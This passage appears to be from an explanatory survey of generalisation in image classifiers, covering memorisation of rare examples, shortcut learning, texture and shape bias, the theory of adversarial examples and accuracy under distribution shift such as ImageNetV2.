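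Suppose, for example, that each coordinate matches its group's sign 75 per cent of the time. A majority vote over a group of 1,000 coordinates almost always recovers the sign, but the network is not given the groups. Cornacchia and Massoulié prove that a two-layer network can still learn the label from a number of examples that grows only as (log d)², where d is the number of coordinates. Increasing d from a thousand to a million raises that number about fourfold.

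The proof assumes that the total signal grows in proportion to d and that no group's share of it shrinks towards zero. When d is large, a signal this strong makes clusters visible even in the raw distances between inputs, unlike the two clouds in the second section, whose centres were only 6 apart in 10,000 dimensions. The proof also covers only a simplified form of training, with one step on the first layer, then training of the second layer alone, and fresh examples at every step. The number of steps for the second layer grows like 4ᴺ, so ten hidden signs need about a million times as many steps as none. Within these limits, the theorem supports the idea that the number of hidden factors matters far more than the number of pixels or other measurements.

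In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) explain how the shape of the data can favour shared patterns over memorisation. Their argument starts from the learning rate η. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can therefore settle only where the curvature is at most 20.

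This limit restrains a ReLU unit that is active for many examples much more than one that is active for only a few. A hyperplane that passes deep inside a ball of data leaves a substantial share of the examples on each side, so a unit that bends the function there affects many of them. But when the data lie on the surface of a sphere, a hyperplane can separate a single example from the rest. Liang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with at most one unit per example can then fit any bounded labels at a point of low curvature. Stability therefore does not prevent memorisation in this case, although the proof does not show that gradient descent would find that network.

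The contrast may help explain why Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted noise images so readily. Vectors of Gaussian noise in many dimensions all have nearly the same length, so they lie close to a sphere. Zhang and colleagues suggested a compatible reason, that noise images are further apart than photographs of the same class.

For data on a union of m-dimensional balls, Liang and colleagues prove that the gap between training and test loss shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2m+4)), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. This rate depends on the intrinsic dimension m, not the ambient dimension. However, the bound is very loose and does not predict the error of a real network. Halving it takes 256 times as many examples when m = 2, and about a billion times as many when m = 13, the lower of Pope and colleagues' two estimates of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension.

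### Why memorising rare cases can lower test error

In the XOR example, memorisation is harmless at best. Feldman argues that memorisation can be necessary for high accuracy, because many datasets have a long tail, meaning that a large share of their examples belong to rare subpopulations. A class of bird photographs, for instance, contains many species seen from many angles, and some combinations of species and angle appear only once in the training set.

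Suppose the only training photograph of a kiwi looks so unlike the other birds that nothing else in the data would lead a network to label it "bird". If kiwis make up about one in n of all photographs, where n is the size of the training set, memorising the photograph will help with future kiwis. If the photograph is an oddity that will never recur, memorising it does almost no harm. One example is not enough to tell which case applies, so the best policy is to memorise both kinds of photograph.

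Feldman proves that each unfitted example that is the only one from its subpopulation adds τ₁ to the expected test error, where τ₁ is the average frequency of subpopulations that appear exactly once in the training set. He works this out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Here τ₁ is about 0.47/n, where n is the number of examples, and about 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses the labels of these examples is right a tenth of the time, so its test error is about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, above the optimum of about 15 per cent.

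By the same reasoning, the best policy is to fit a lone example's label if it is probably right, even though some such labels will be wrong. When an example is of a common kind, the classifier can learn the right answer from the other examples, and fitting a wrong label can do harm.

The argument assumes that the network could not have predicted the memorised example's label from the other examples, and that memorising it improves predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. The second assumption is plausible if the network places examples from the same subpopulation close together in feature space. Feldman points to indirect evidence from differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the result. In one comparison, private training lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on MNIST and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on SVHN. Private training also adds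 randomness, so reduced memorisation may not explain the whole loss.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorising wrong patterns may lower accuracy when label noise is high, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) offers a more optimistic extension, suggesting that networks may be able to combine what they have memorised about several rare features.

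### Whether older theory already explains this

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. His central idea is the soft inductive bias, a preference for some functions over others that fit the data equally well, without ruling any out. One example is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the penalty favours the line, but the polynomial can still bend when the data require it. In Wilson's tests on three regression problems, this polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, whatever the amount of data. A similar polynomial of degree 150 could fit pure noise.

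Wilson also reproduces the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method that predicts from the similarity between inputs. The Gaussian process fits all the training labels and still generalises reasonably well. This is strong evidence that neural networks are not the only models that can fit noisy labels and still generalise.

The theory he has in mind assigns each possible classifier h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier then satisfies

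test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

If P(h) is 2⁻ᵏ for a classifier that a fixed code can describe in k bits, the bound is lower for classifiers with shorter descriptions. With 50,000 examples, zero training error and δ = 0.05, it limits the test error to about 8 per cent for a classifier of 1,000 bits and 26 per cent for one of 10,000 bits. Fitting 50,000 random labels from ten classes almost always takes about 166,000 bits, which raises the bound above 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. Unlike Rademacher complexity, the bound can therefore distinguish a network that has learned true labels from one that has memorised random ones. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6 per cent on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters.

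Wilson doubts that stochastic gradient descent is essential to the bias towards simple solutions. In work he cites, researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained in the usual way. He suggests that in large networks, settings of the weights that generalise well greatly outnumber those that fit the training data but generalise badly. He still thinks neural networks are distinctive in some ways, above all in learning which inputs to treat as similar.

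Sterkenburg and colleagues object that Wilson uses "simplicity" in a different sense from the classical theorems. Those theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and they hold even if every function in a small class is complicated. Wilson appeals to the simplicity of an individual function. This depends on the language used to describe the function, since a description that is short in one code can be long in another. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to generalisation without further assumptions. The bound above holds for any choice of P, but it is tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, and whether they do depends on the data.

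An example from Zhang and colleagues supports this objection. When gradient descent trains a linear model from zero, it finds the solution with the smallest weights that fits the data, and small weights are one notion of simplicity. On MNIST, such a solution had a norm (the length of its weight vector) of about 220 and a test error of 1.2 per cent. After the researchers preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390, but the error fell to 0.6 per cent.

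As Wilson argues, established theory can certify a network's accuracy once someone has shown that the network fits the data and compresses well. But the theory doesn't explain why networks trained on photographs compress well, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. Wilson answers that both networks and real-world data are biased towards short descriptions, but this is an assumption about the world that doesn't follow from the bound.

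### The same-distribution assumption

All these guarantees concern new examples from the training distribution. Xu and colleagues test their network on the same four clusters, and Feldman's rare subpopulations are just as rare in the test data. Wilson's bound limits the error only on the distribution the n examples came from.

The XOR classifier shows how little this guarantees when conditions change. With m₁ = (3, 0) and m₂ = (0, 3), it labels all four centres correctly. Suppose a change in the measuring equipment adds 4 to the second coordinate of every input. The clusters keep their shapes and stay the same distance apart, but the centre at (3, 0) moves to (3, 4), where the score is 9 − 12 = −3. The other positive centre also gets a negative score, so the classifier now assigns all four clusters to the negative class.

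## Shortcuts and adversarial examples

The XOR classifier failed because a change in the measuring equipment moved all its inputs. A classifier can also fail because it separates its training classes by a different feature from the one people had in mind when they chose the labels. Relying on any feature that matches the labels lowers the training loss, even if that feature has little to do with the object in the picture.

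*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. These rules rely on features that predict the label in the training distribution but not under the conditions that matter. The usual example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can learn to recognise them partly by the grass and then miss a cow on a beach. A test set from the same source will not reveal the problem, because its cows stand on grass too, and a user who only photographs cows in meadows might never notice it.

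### Two features that predict equally well

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset in which each input joins an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either part alone perfectly predicts the label. One class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck. Networks trained on these pairs relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph with one from the other class made no difference. Using larger networks, adding regularisation or combining several networks did not change this.

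This is an extreme case of simplicity bias. One explanation is that once the network uses the digit, learning from the photograph can reduce the loss only slightly. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient from an example with respect to the scores is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class. Once the digit has raised that probability from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient is a fiftieth of what it was. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) call this effect gradient starvation.

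Nothing in the data makes the photograph the intended feature, so ignoring it is not a mistake in itself. Ignoring it does harm only if the digit later stops predicting the label.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, got a small network to use the photographs by blocking what earlier networks had learned. He used the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into parts that each respond to one direction in the layer's input. He trained a four-layer network and took the three strongest input directions from each weight matrix. He then started again with new random weights, removing those directions from the weights and from every gradient step. Each further round blocked three more directions.

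To see which half a network relied on, Yunis swapped either the digit or the photograph for one from the other class and kept the label. In the first rounds, swapping digits caused errors in almost 100 per cent of cases and swapping photographs had no effect. In late rounds, swapping photographs caused errors in more than 60 per cent of cases. The training error stayed near zero throughout, but the error on ordinary new pairs rose, because Yunis had made the networks rely mainly on the photographs, which are harder to classify than the digits.

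The method did not work on larger networks. Yunis trained groups of ResNet-18s on small ImageNet pictures, then fitted a linear probe to each group's combined features to classify CIFAR-100. Groups trained with blocked directions reached 30.4 per cent accuracy, about the same as groups that differed only in their random starting weights (29.8 per cent). He suspects that the later networks learned the same features again in a different arrangement. Penalising each new network for having features similar to an earlier network's raised accuracy to 35.7 per cent, but the same penalty did not improve language models.

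### When a few examples contradict the shortcut

The joined images never contradict the shortcut, but real collections usually contain a few exceptions, such as cows on beaches. In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied this case with a version of CIFAR-10 in which most images of a class share a type of visual corruption. In roughly the first 60 of 500 epochs, accuracy rose quickly on images that fitted the shortcut, and the feature space moved towards the simplex of neural collapse. The network then began to fit the images that contradicted the shortcut, apparently by memorising them. The training loss fell to zero, but accuracy on new images of this kind stayed low and their features did not collapse.

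Wang and colleagues suggest that a few contrary examples cannot easily rearrange a feature space already organised around a shortcut. They expect the features to collapse completely if there are no contrary examples. The class means would then be as tidy as if the network had learned the intended feature, so measuring collapse on the training images could not reveal the shortcut.

### How more data can help and then hurt

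Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use data compression to predict which feature a network will rely on. Suppose someone has to send the labels of N images to a person who already has the images. The sender can first describe a model p that predicts the labels, then send whatever the model leaves uncertain. The expected total length in bits is

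L(p) + N × average of −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the length of the model's description and p(y | x) is the probability it gives to the correct label y for image x. A coin toss between two classes costs one bit per label, and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.

With few images, the description of the model makes up most of the total, so the shortest message uses a simple model. With many images, the cost per label matters more. The following made-up costs show the consequence for a network that could use the colour of a digit, its shape, or its shape together with a set of hidden watermarks:

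| Features used | Model, bits | Bits per label | Total, 1,000 images | Total, 10,000 images | Total, 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.8 | 900 | 8,100 | 80,100 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 51,000 |
| Shape and watermarks | 10,000 | 0.2 | 10,200 | 12,000 | 30,000 |

Colour gives the shortest message up to 3,000 images, shape does between 3,000 and 30,000, and the watermarks do above 30,000. If only shape is reliable outside the training data, the network is most robust in the middle range, where it has enough data to stop using colour, a simple shortcut, but too little to start using the watermarks, a complicated one.

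Marty and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits that networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The training data came from several "environments", which differed in how colour was related to the label. Each environment also had its own bank of random watermark patterns in the last column of pixels. The researchers varied how reliable the features were and how many watermark patterns a network would have to learn. The predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with those of trained networks. As predicted, making the colour less reliable led networks to abandon it with less data, and adding watermark patterns made them start using the watermarks later.

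Some of this agreement comes from how Marty and colleagues estimate L(p). They train networks on data in which only one feature is informative and add up the extra loss on new examples until the network has learned it. A simple feature is therefore one that such a network learns from few examples, so we should expect networks trained on few examples to use it. The definition partly answers the objection from Sterkenburg and colleagues that simplicity depends on the choice of code, because the learning procedure supplies the code. The theory must still correctly predict which feature a network uses when several are present, and the correlation is good evidence that it does so on these digits.

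The account assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features and that networks switch abruptly between models, but the trained networks moved gradually. It would also be hard to apply to ordinary photographs, because someone would have to list the candidate features first and would leave out any shortcut they didn't suspect.

### Texture or shape

A long-running dispute about unintended features in photographs concerns texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) generated images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. People mostly identified these images by shape, whereas convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, such as ResNet-50, mostly identified them by texture.

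Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the design of these "cue-conflict" images. The texture often came with pieces of outline and colour, and it filled the background, so it covered more of the picture than the shape did. The human participants answered by clicking on icons showing the objects' silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

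Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time. They removed colour by turning pictures grey and reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up parts such as wheels or ears. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that they kept:

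| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training depended far more on local shape than people did. Modern training methods reduced the difference without changing the architecture, though several other recent networks remained just as dependent on local shape.

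A cue-conflict test measures which feature determines the answer when texture and shape disagree, while suppression measures how much accuracy a network loses without one of them. A network can therefore show a strong texture preference in the first test and little dependence on texture in the second. For example, a classifier might compute 3t + 2s, where the texture t and the shape s are each +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and answer "cat" if the result is positive. An image with a cat's shape and a dog's texture scores −3 + 2 = −1, so the classifier follows texture whenever the two conflict. But removing the texture from a picture of a cat sets t to 0, which leaves a score of 2, and the answer is still right.

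Comparing the columns of the table is risky because the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape. These percentages are not on a common scale, but a stronger filter would probably have done more damage. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces.

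The result for shuffled pictures is more informative. The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on them, even though each piece keeps its texture. Unless the artificial edges caused the drop, texture alone is probably not enough for such a network. The result doesn't show that the network would classify by shape when shape and texture indicate different classes.

Relying on texture is not always a shortcut. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images, it depended most on texture, while on medical images it relied more on colour. A ploughed field has no characteristic outline, so its texture may be the feature people want a classifier to learn.

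### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. Suppose the last layer receives two features, one for the kind of bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and one for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). If most training photographs show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the network might give the bird feature a weight of 1 and the background feature a weight of 3. A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the network classifies it as a landbird. Changing the weights to 1 and 0 would correct the answer without changing any earlier layer.

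Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this remedy in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They froze the earlier layers and retrained only the last one on a smaller set of images in which the background did not predict the bird. This recovered much of the accuracy the networks had lost on birds in unusual surroundings. The feature vectors had therefore often contained the intended feature, but the last layer had given it too little weight. Burgert and colleagues cite similar findings that deeper layers contain information about shape that networks do not consistently use.

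The remedy requires someone to know about the shortcut and collect images that break it. It also cannot supply information that the feature vectors lack, and they may contain little besides the shortcut if the shortcut is perfect. Yunis trained linear probes to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of his networks for the joined images. The probes were right 65 per cent of the time on networks from early rounds, which relied on the digit, and 69 per cent on networks from late rounds, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yunis notes that the probes were nearly as powerful as the networks, so they may have learned part of the distinction between cars and trucks on their own.

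*Feature Contamination* (2024) describes a failure that retraining the last layer may not fix. According to the paper, a network learns background features even when they are uncorrelated with the label, because a ReLU hidden unit usually responds more to one class than to the other.

A small example shows how this can happen. Each input has two numbers. The first, x₁, is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second, x₂, is the brightness of the background, which is 1 in every training image. At the start of training, gradient descent moves the weights of a linear classifier roughly along the average of label times input. With equal numbers in both classes, this average is (1, 0), because the contributions of the background cancel. But a ReLU unit learns only from the examples that activate it. If these all belong to the positive class, the average is (1, 1), and the unit picks up the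 background as strongly as the useful feature. A unit for the negative class moves towards (−1, 1) in the same way. Together they compute

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ + x₂).

This gives 2 and −2 for the two classes, so the contamination does no harm in training. But if the background brightness changes to −1, both units output zero for every image. A new last layer could not separate the classes, because it would receive identical feature vectors for both.

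The paper also reports that training a network to reproduce the features of one that copes well with changed conditions was not enough to make it cope well too. The findings of Kirichenko and colleagues are compatible with the paper's because they concern backgrounds that do predict the label, and because features can be partly contaminated and still be good enough for a better last layer to use.

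### How a small shift can change the answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network change its answer. The alteration to a photograph can be too faint for a person to notice. Such examples seem to conflict with the idea that networks find well-separated clusters, because an image deep inside a cluster should need a large change to leave it.

A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Take k cluster centres μ₁, …, μ_k in d dimensions, all perpendicular to one another and each of length √d. Every cluster has a label y_j of +1 or −1. A classifier can add up the centres with their labels,

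w = y₁μ₁ + y₂μ₂ + … + y_kμ_k,

and give an input x the score w · x. At the centre μ_j, all the other terms vanish and the score is y_j × d, which has the right sign. The length of w is √(kd), since it is the sum of k perpendicular vectors of length √d. The distance from a centre to the border is the size of the score divided by the length of w, or d / √(kd) = √(d/k). Any shift longer than this in the right direction changes the answer. Two centres, by contrast, are √(2d) apart.

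For d = 10,000 and k = 100, a shift just over 10 is enough, although the centres are 141 apart. If the example is positive, the shift subtracts a hundredth of every centre with a positive label and adds a hundredth of every centre with a negative one. If the example is negative, it does the reverse. Each of these changes moves the score by only 100, but all hundred move it in the same direction and together cancel the original score of 10,000. The shifted point is still far closer to its own centre than to any other.

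A classifier can separate these clusters without this weakness. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) constructs a ReLU network with one hidden unit per cluster. Each unit computes max(0, 4μ_j · x/d − 2), which is 2 at its own cluster's centre and 0 at all the others. In the example, reducing this network's score at a centre to zero takes a shift of 50 instead of 10. If the clusters are tight, it would also take a large shift to change the output of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between classes suggest that robust classifiers are possible for real images too.

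### What training finds

Frei and colleagues prove that training two-layer ReLU networks by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, leads to a fragile network in this setting, even though robust ones exist. If the training loss becomes low enough, the weights converge in direction to a solution that classifies new examples almost perfectly. But shifting the inputs by at most a constant times √(d/k) changes nearly all of its classifications if each label has a fixed share of the clusters. This holds for any number of hidden units.

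The same shift, either added or subtracted, works for almost every input and for every network that this kind of training might reach. In practice, researchers have found that a single alteration can fool a network on many images, and that an alteration designed for one network often fools others.

The theorem applies only if the clusters are nearly perpendicular and not too noisy. For d = 10,000 dimensions and k = 100 clusters, the noise in each coordinate must have a standard deviation below about 0.0024, compared with a typical size of 1 for the coordinates of the centres. The noise can be larger if there are more dimensions or fewer clusters.

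*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows how the fragile solution arises. It follows gradient descent step by step and proves that each hidden unit's weights come close to a multiple of the average of all the cluster centres with one label. The network then has in effect one detector for "any positive cluster" and one for "any negative cluster", and a shift of order √(d/k) is enough to make it misclassify, as explained above. The proof fixes the second-layer weights and assumes that d grows at least as fast as k¹⁰. Taken literally, that would mean 10²⁰ dimensions for 100 clusters, so the worked example is far outside the range the theorem covers.

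Li and colleagues also prove that training with more detailed labels removes the weakness. If the network is trained to predict the cluster instead of just the positive or negative label, each unit learns a single centre, and the resulting classifier withstands shifts of order √d. This robustness depends on gradient descent as well as the labels, because they construct a fragile network that also identifies the clusters correctly, but gradient descent finds the robust one.

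Experiments on real images fit this account. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 to sort CIFAR-10 images into two groups of five classes and another to name all ten classes, then combined the second network's scores into the same two groups. The network trained on ten classes kept more of its accuracy as the alterations grew stronger. Networks trained to name digits also kept more of their accuracy than networks trained to tell odd digits from even ones. Ten labels carry more information than two, which might improve robustness in other ways. However, in a separate test, they trained only two new layers on top of a pretrained network and found the predicted averages in the weights with two labels, and mostly separate class directions with ten.

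### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a broader explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function of the input, and call it useful if it correlates with the label. A useful feature is non-robust if a small change to the input can reverse that correlation. Images may contain many patterns that are too faint for people to see but predict the class, even in new images. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalise it for using these patterns, and an attacker can change them without changing anything a person would notice.

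In their main experiment, they altered images slightly so that a trained network assigned them to a different class, then relabelled them with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". New networks trained only on these images did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. Since the visible content of the training images did not match their labels, the networks must have learned something else that also predicts the class of ordinary images.

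One objection is that the alterations may have added faint traces of ordinary cat features, which would be robust if they were stronger. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which they gave every image in a class the label of the next class. Anything the networks learned from the visible content would then lead them to the wrong answer on ordinary images, yet they still beat chance. The faint traces are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

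Nakkiran (2019) objected in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples involve no useful features. He constructed alterations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and networks trained on the altered, relabelled images learned nothing that helped with ordinary images. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues therefore shows only that some adversarial alterations contain useful patterns.

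In the cluster example, the summed score w · x is a useful, non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, but it contains no faint pattern that a robust classifier would have to give up. It is a sum of k features that are each robust when a separate unit detects them, and the sum is fragile because of how training combines them. Alterations that transfer between networks do not prove that the data contain hidden patterns, because Frei and colleagues derive such transfer from the training method and the arrangement of the clusters.

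Models that tolerate changed conditions better can also be less resistant to direct attack. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the strength of simplicity bias in CLIP models. They measured it as a network's sensitivity to gradual changes across an image, divided by its sensitivity to fine detail. Making the activation functions of a ResNet-50 version smoother raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, almost entirely by reducing the sensitivity to detail. After further training on specific tasks, models with a stronger bias tended to do better under changed conditions and against attacks designed on other networks, but worse against attacks aimed at them directly. These results are correlations. The measure also captures only one sense of simplicity, since networks learned the digits in the joined images first even though the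 digits have sharp edges and plenty of fine detail.

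## Familiar classes under changed conditions

Nobody can list every shortcut a network might have learned, so researchers also test networks on new images of the same classes, from a different source or in a different style. The mildest such test uses new images collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible.

### Collecting ImageNet a second time

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. For the new ImageNet test set, known as ImageNetV2, they searched Flickr for pictures uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals. Paid online workers picked the images that showed a given class from grids of 48 candidates, with at least ten workers judging each image. The researchers then drew ten images for each of the 1,000 classes, chosen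 so that workers had picked them about as often as the original images. They also removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. In a test of 10,000 images, chance would account for only about one point either way.

Accuracy on the new ImageNet images was about 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one. The ranking of the models barely changed. These results are evidence against the explanation that accuracy fell because the old test images had been overused. For about a decade, researchers had kept the designs that scored well on those images, so some of the reported progress might have been luck, but gains due to luck should have shrunk on the new test. Recht and colleagues could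 not exclude a form of overuse that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, but they think it more likely that the new images are slightly harder.

How much harder a new test set is depends on how its images are selected. Recht and colleagues drew two further test sets from the same pool of candidates, using images that workers had picked more often. On the main set, whose images workers had picked 73 per cent of the time on average, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. It was 3.2 points lower on the set averaging 85 per cent, and 2.1 points higher on the set averaging 93 per cent.

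It is odd that the main set was so much harder, since workers picked the original images only 71 per cent of the time. Noise in the votes may partly explain this. An image that half of all workers would pick still gets at least seven votes out of ten about 17 per cent of the time. If the new pool contained more of these doubtful images than the original collection, matching the measured frequencies would let more of them in. The new images do not seem harder for people, though. In a small test on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old and new images that were hardest for the models.

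### Accuracy on the line

The relation between old and new accuracy is closer to a straight line on the probit scale. This scale replaces an accuracy with the value that has that share of a standard normal distribution below it. For example, 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. The last column below gives some of the ImageNet results on this scale.

| Classifier | Original accuracy, % | New accuracy, % | Loss in points | Loss on the probit scale |
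|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (older than deep networks) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| PNASNet (the best in the study) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.36 |

Recht and colleagues sketch how such a pattern could arise. In their model, each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ turns probit values back into probabilities. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). Making every image harder by the same amount raises μ, which lowers every classifier's accuracy equally on the probit scale and preserves their order. They offer this model as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation.

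In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity across more than 3,000 trained models and many kinds of shift. On the probit scale, a straight line relating accuracy on CIFAR-10 to accuracy on a re-collected version of it explained 99.7 per cent of the variation between models. The figure was 98.4 per cent for satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world. Changing a network's size, regularisation or length of training, or training it on anything from 1 to 80 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, moved it along the line but not off it. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression lay on the same line. Deep networks were more accurate under both conditions, but no more robust to the shift than their accuracy on the original data predicted.

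Miller and colleagues prove that probit accuracies before and after a shift must fall on a line in a simple case with two Gaussian clusters, centred at μ and −μ, with noise σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ · μ / (σ‖θ‖)). The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the noise by γ, and pushes the centres apart by a fixed amount in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to θ, so the push hardly affects accuracy. The shift therefore multiplies the probit accuracy by α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy drops to 87.5, and one with 80 per cent drops to 72.

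The argument fails when the shift is related to the direction the classifier uses. The faulty equipment that made the XOR classifier fail moved every input along one of the two directions on which the classifier's score depended. The argument also fails when noise changes the shape of the clusters. When Miller and colleagues added equal noise in all directions to CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44 per cent of the variation. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, the line explained 93 per cent.

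Under some practical shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar data doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on new data either. In Camelyon17, a classifier has to detect tumours in tissue images, and the test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent. A hospital that chose one of these models by its ordinary test score could therefore have got one that was useless on its own images.

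*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data, combined with nuisance features that carry no useful information about the class, can be enough to produce a negative correlation between accuracy under the original conditions and accuracy under changed ones. Memorising noisy labels is therefore not always harmless. A classifier may fit a wrong label by putting a little weight on many irrelevant features, which barely affects its accuracy until a change in conditions moves those features together.

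### Effective robustness

Where the line does hold, it provides a baseline. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define a model's effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy achieve.

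The straight-line fit for ImageNetV2 predicts that a model with 75 per cent accuracy on the original test will reach 1.11 × 75 − 20.2, or about 63 per cent, on the new one. If it reaches 69 per cent, its effective robustness is 6 points. A model with 85 per cent on the original test and 75 per cent on the new one is more accurate on both, but its effective robustness is only about 1 point, because the line predicts 74 per cent.

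A network can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate under changed conditions than an ordinary network. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that uses the worst frame in a short stretch of video. Yet the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, because adversarial training had lowered their general accuracy so much.

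Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most robustness techniques, including many that worked against artificial noise and blur, had no effect on natural shifts such as ImageNetV2. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 2.1 points higher under shift than its accuracy on the original test set predicted, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored slightly lower than predicted.

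### CLIP and its captions

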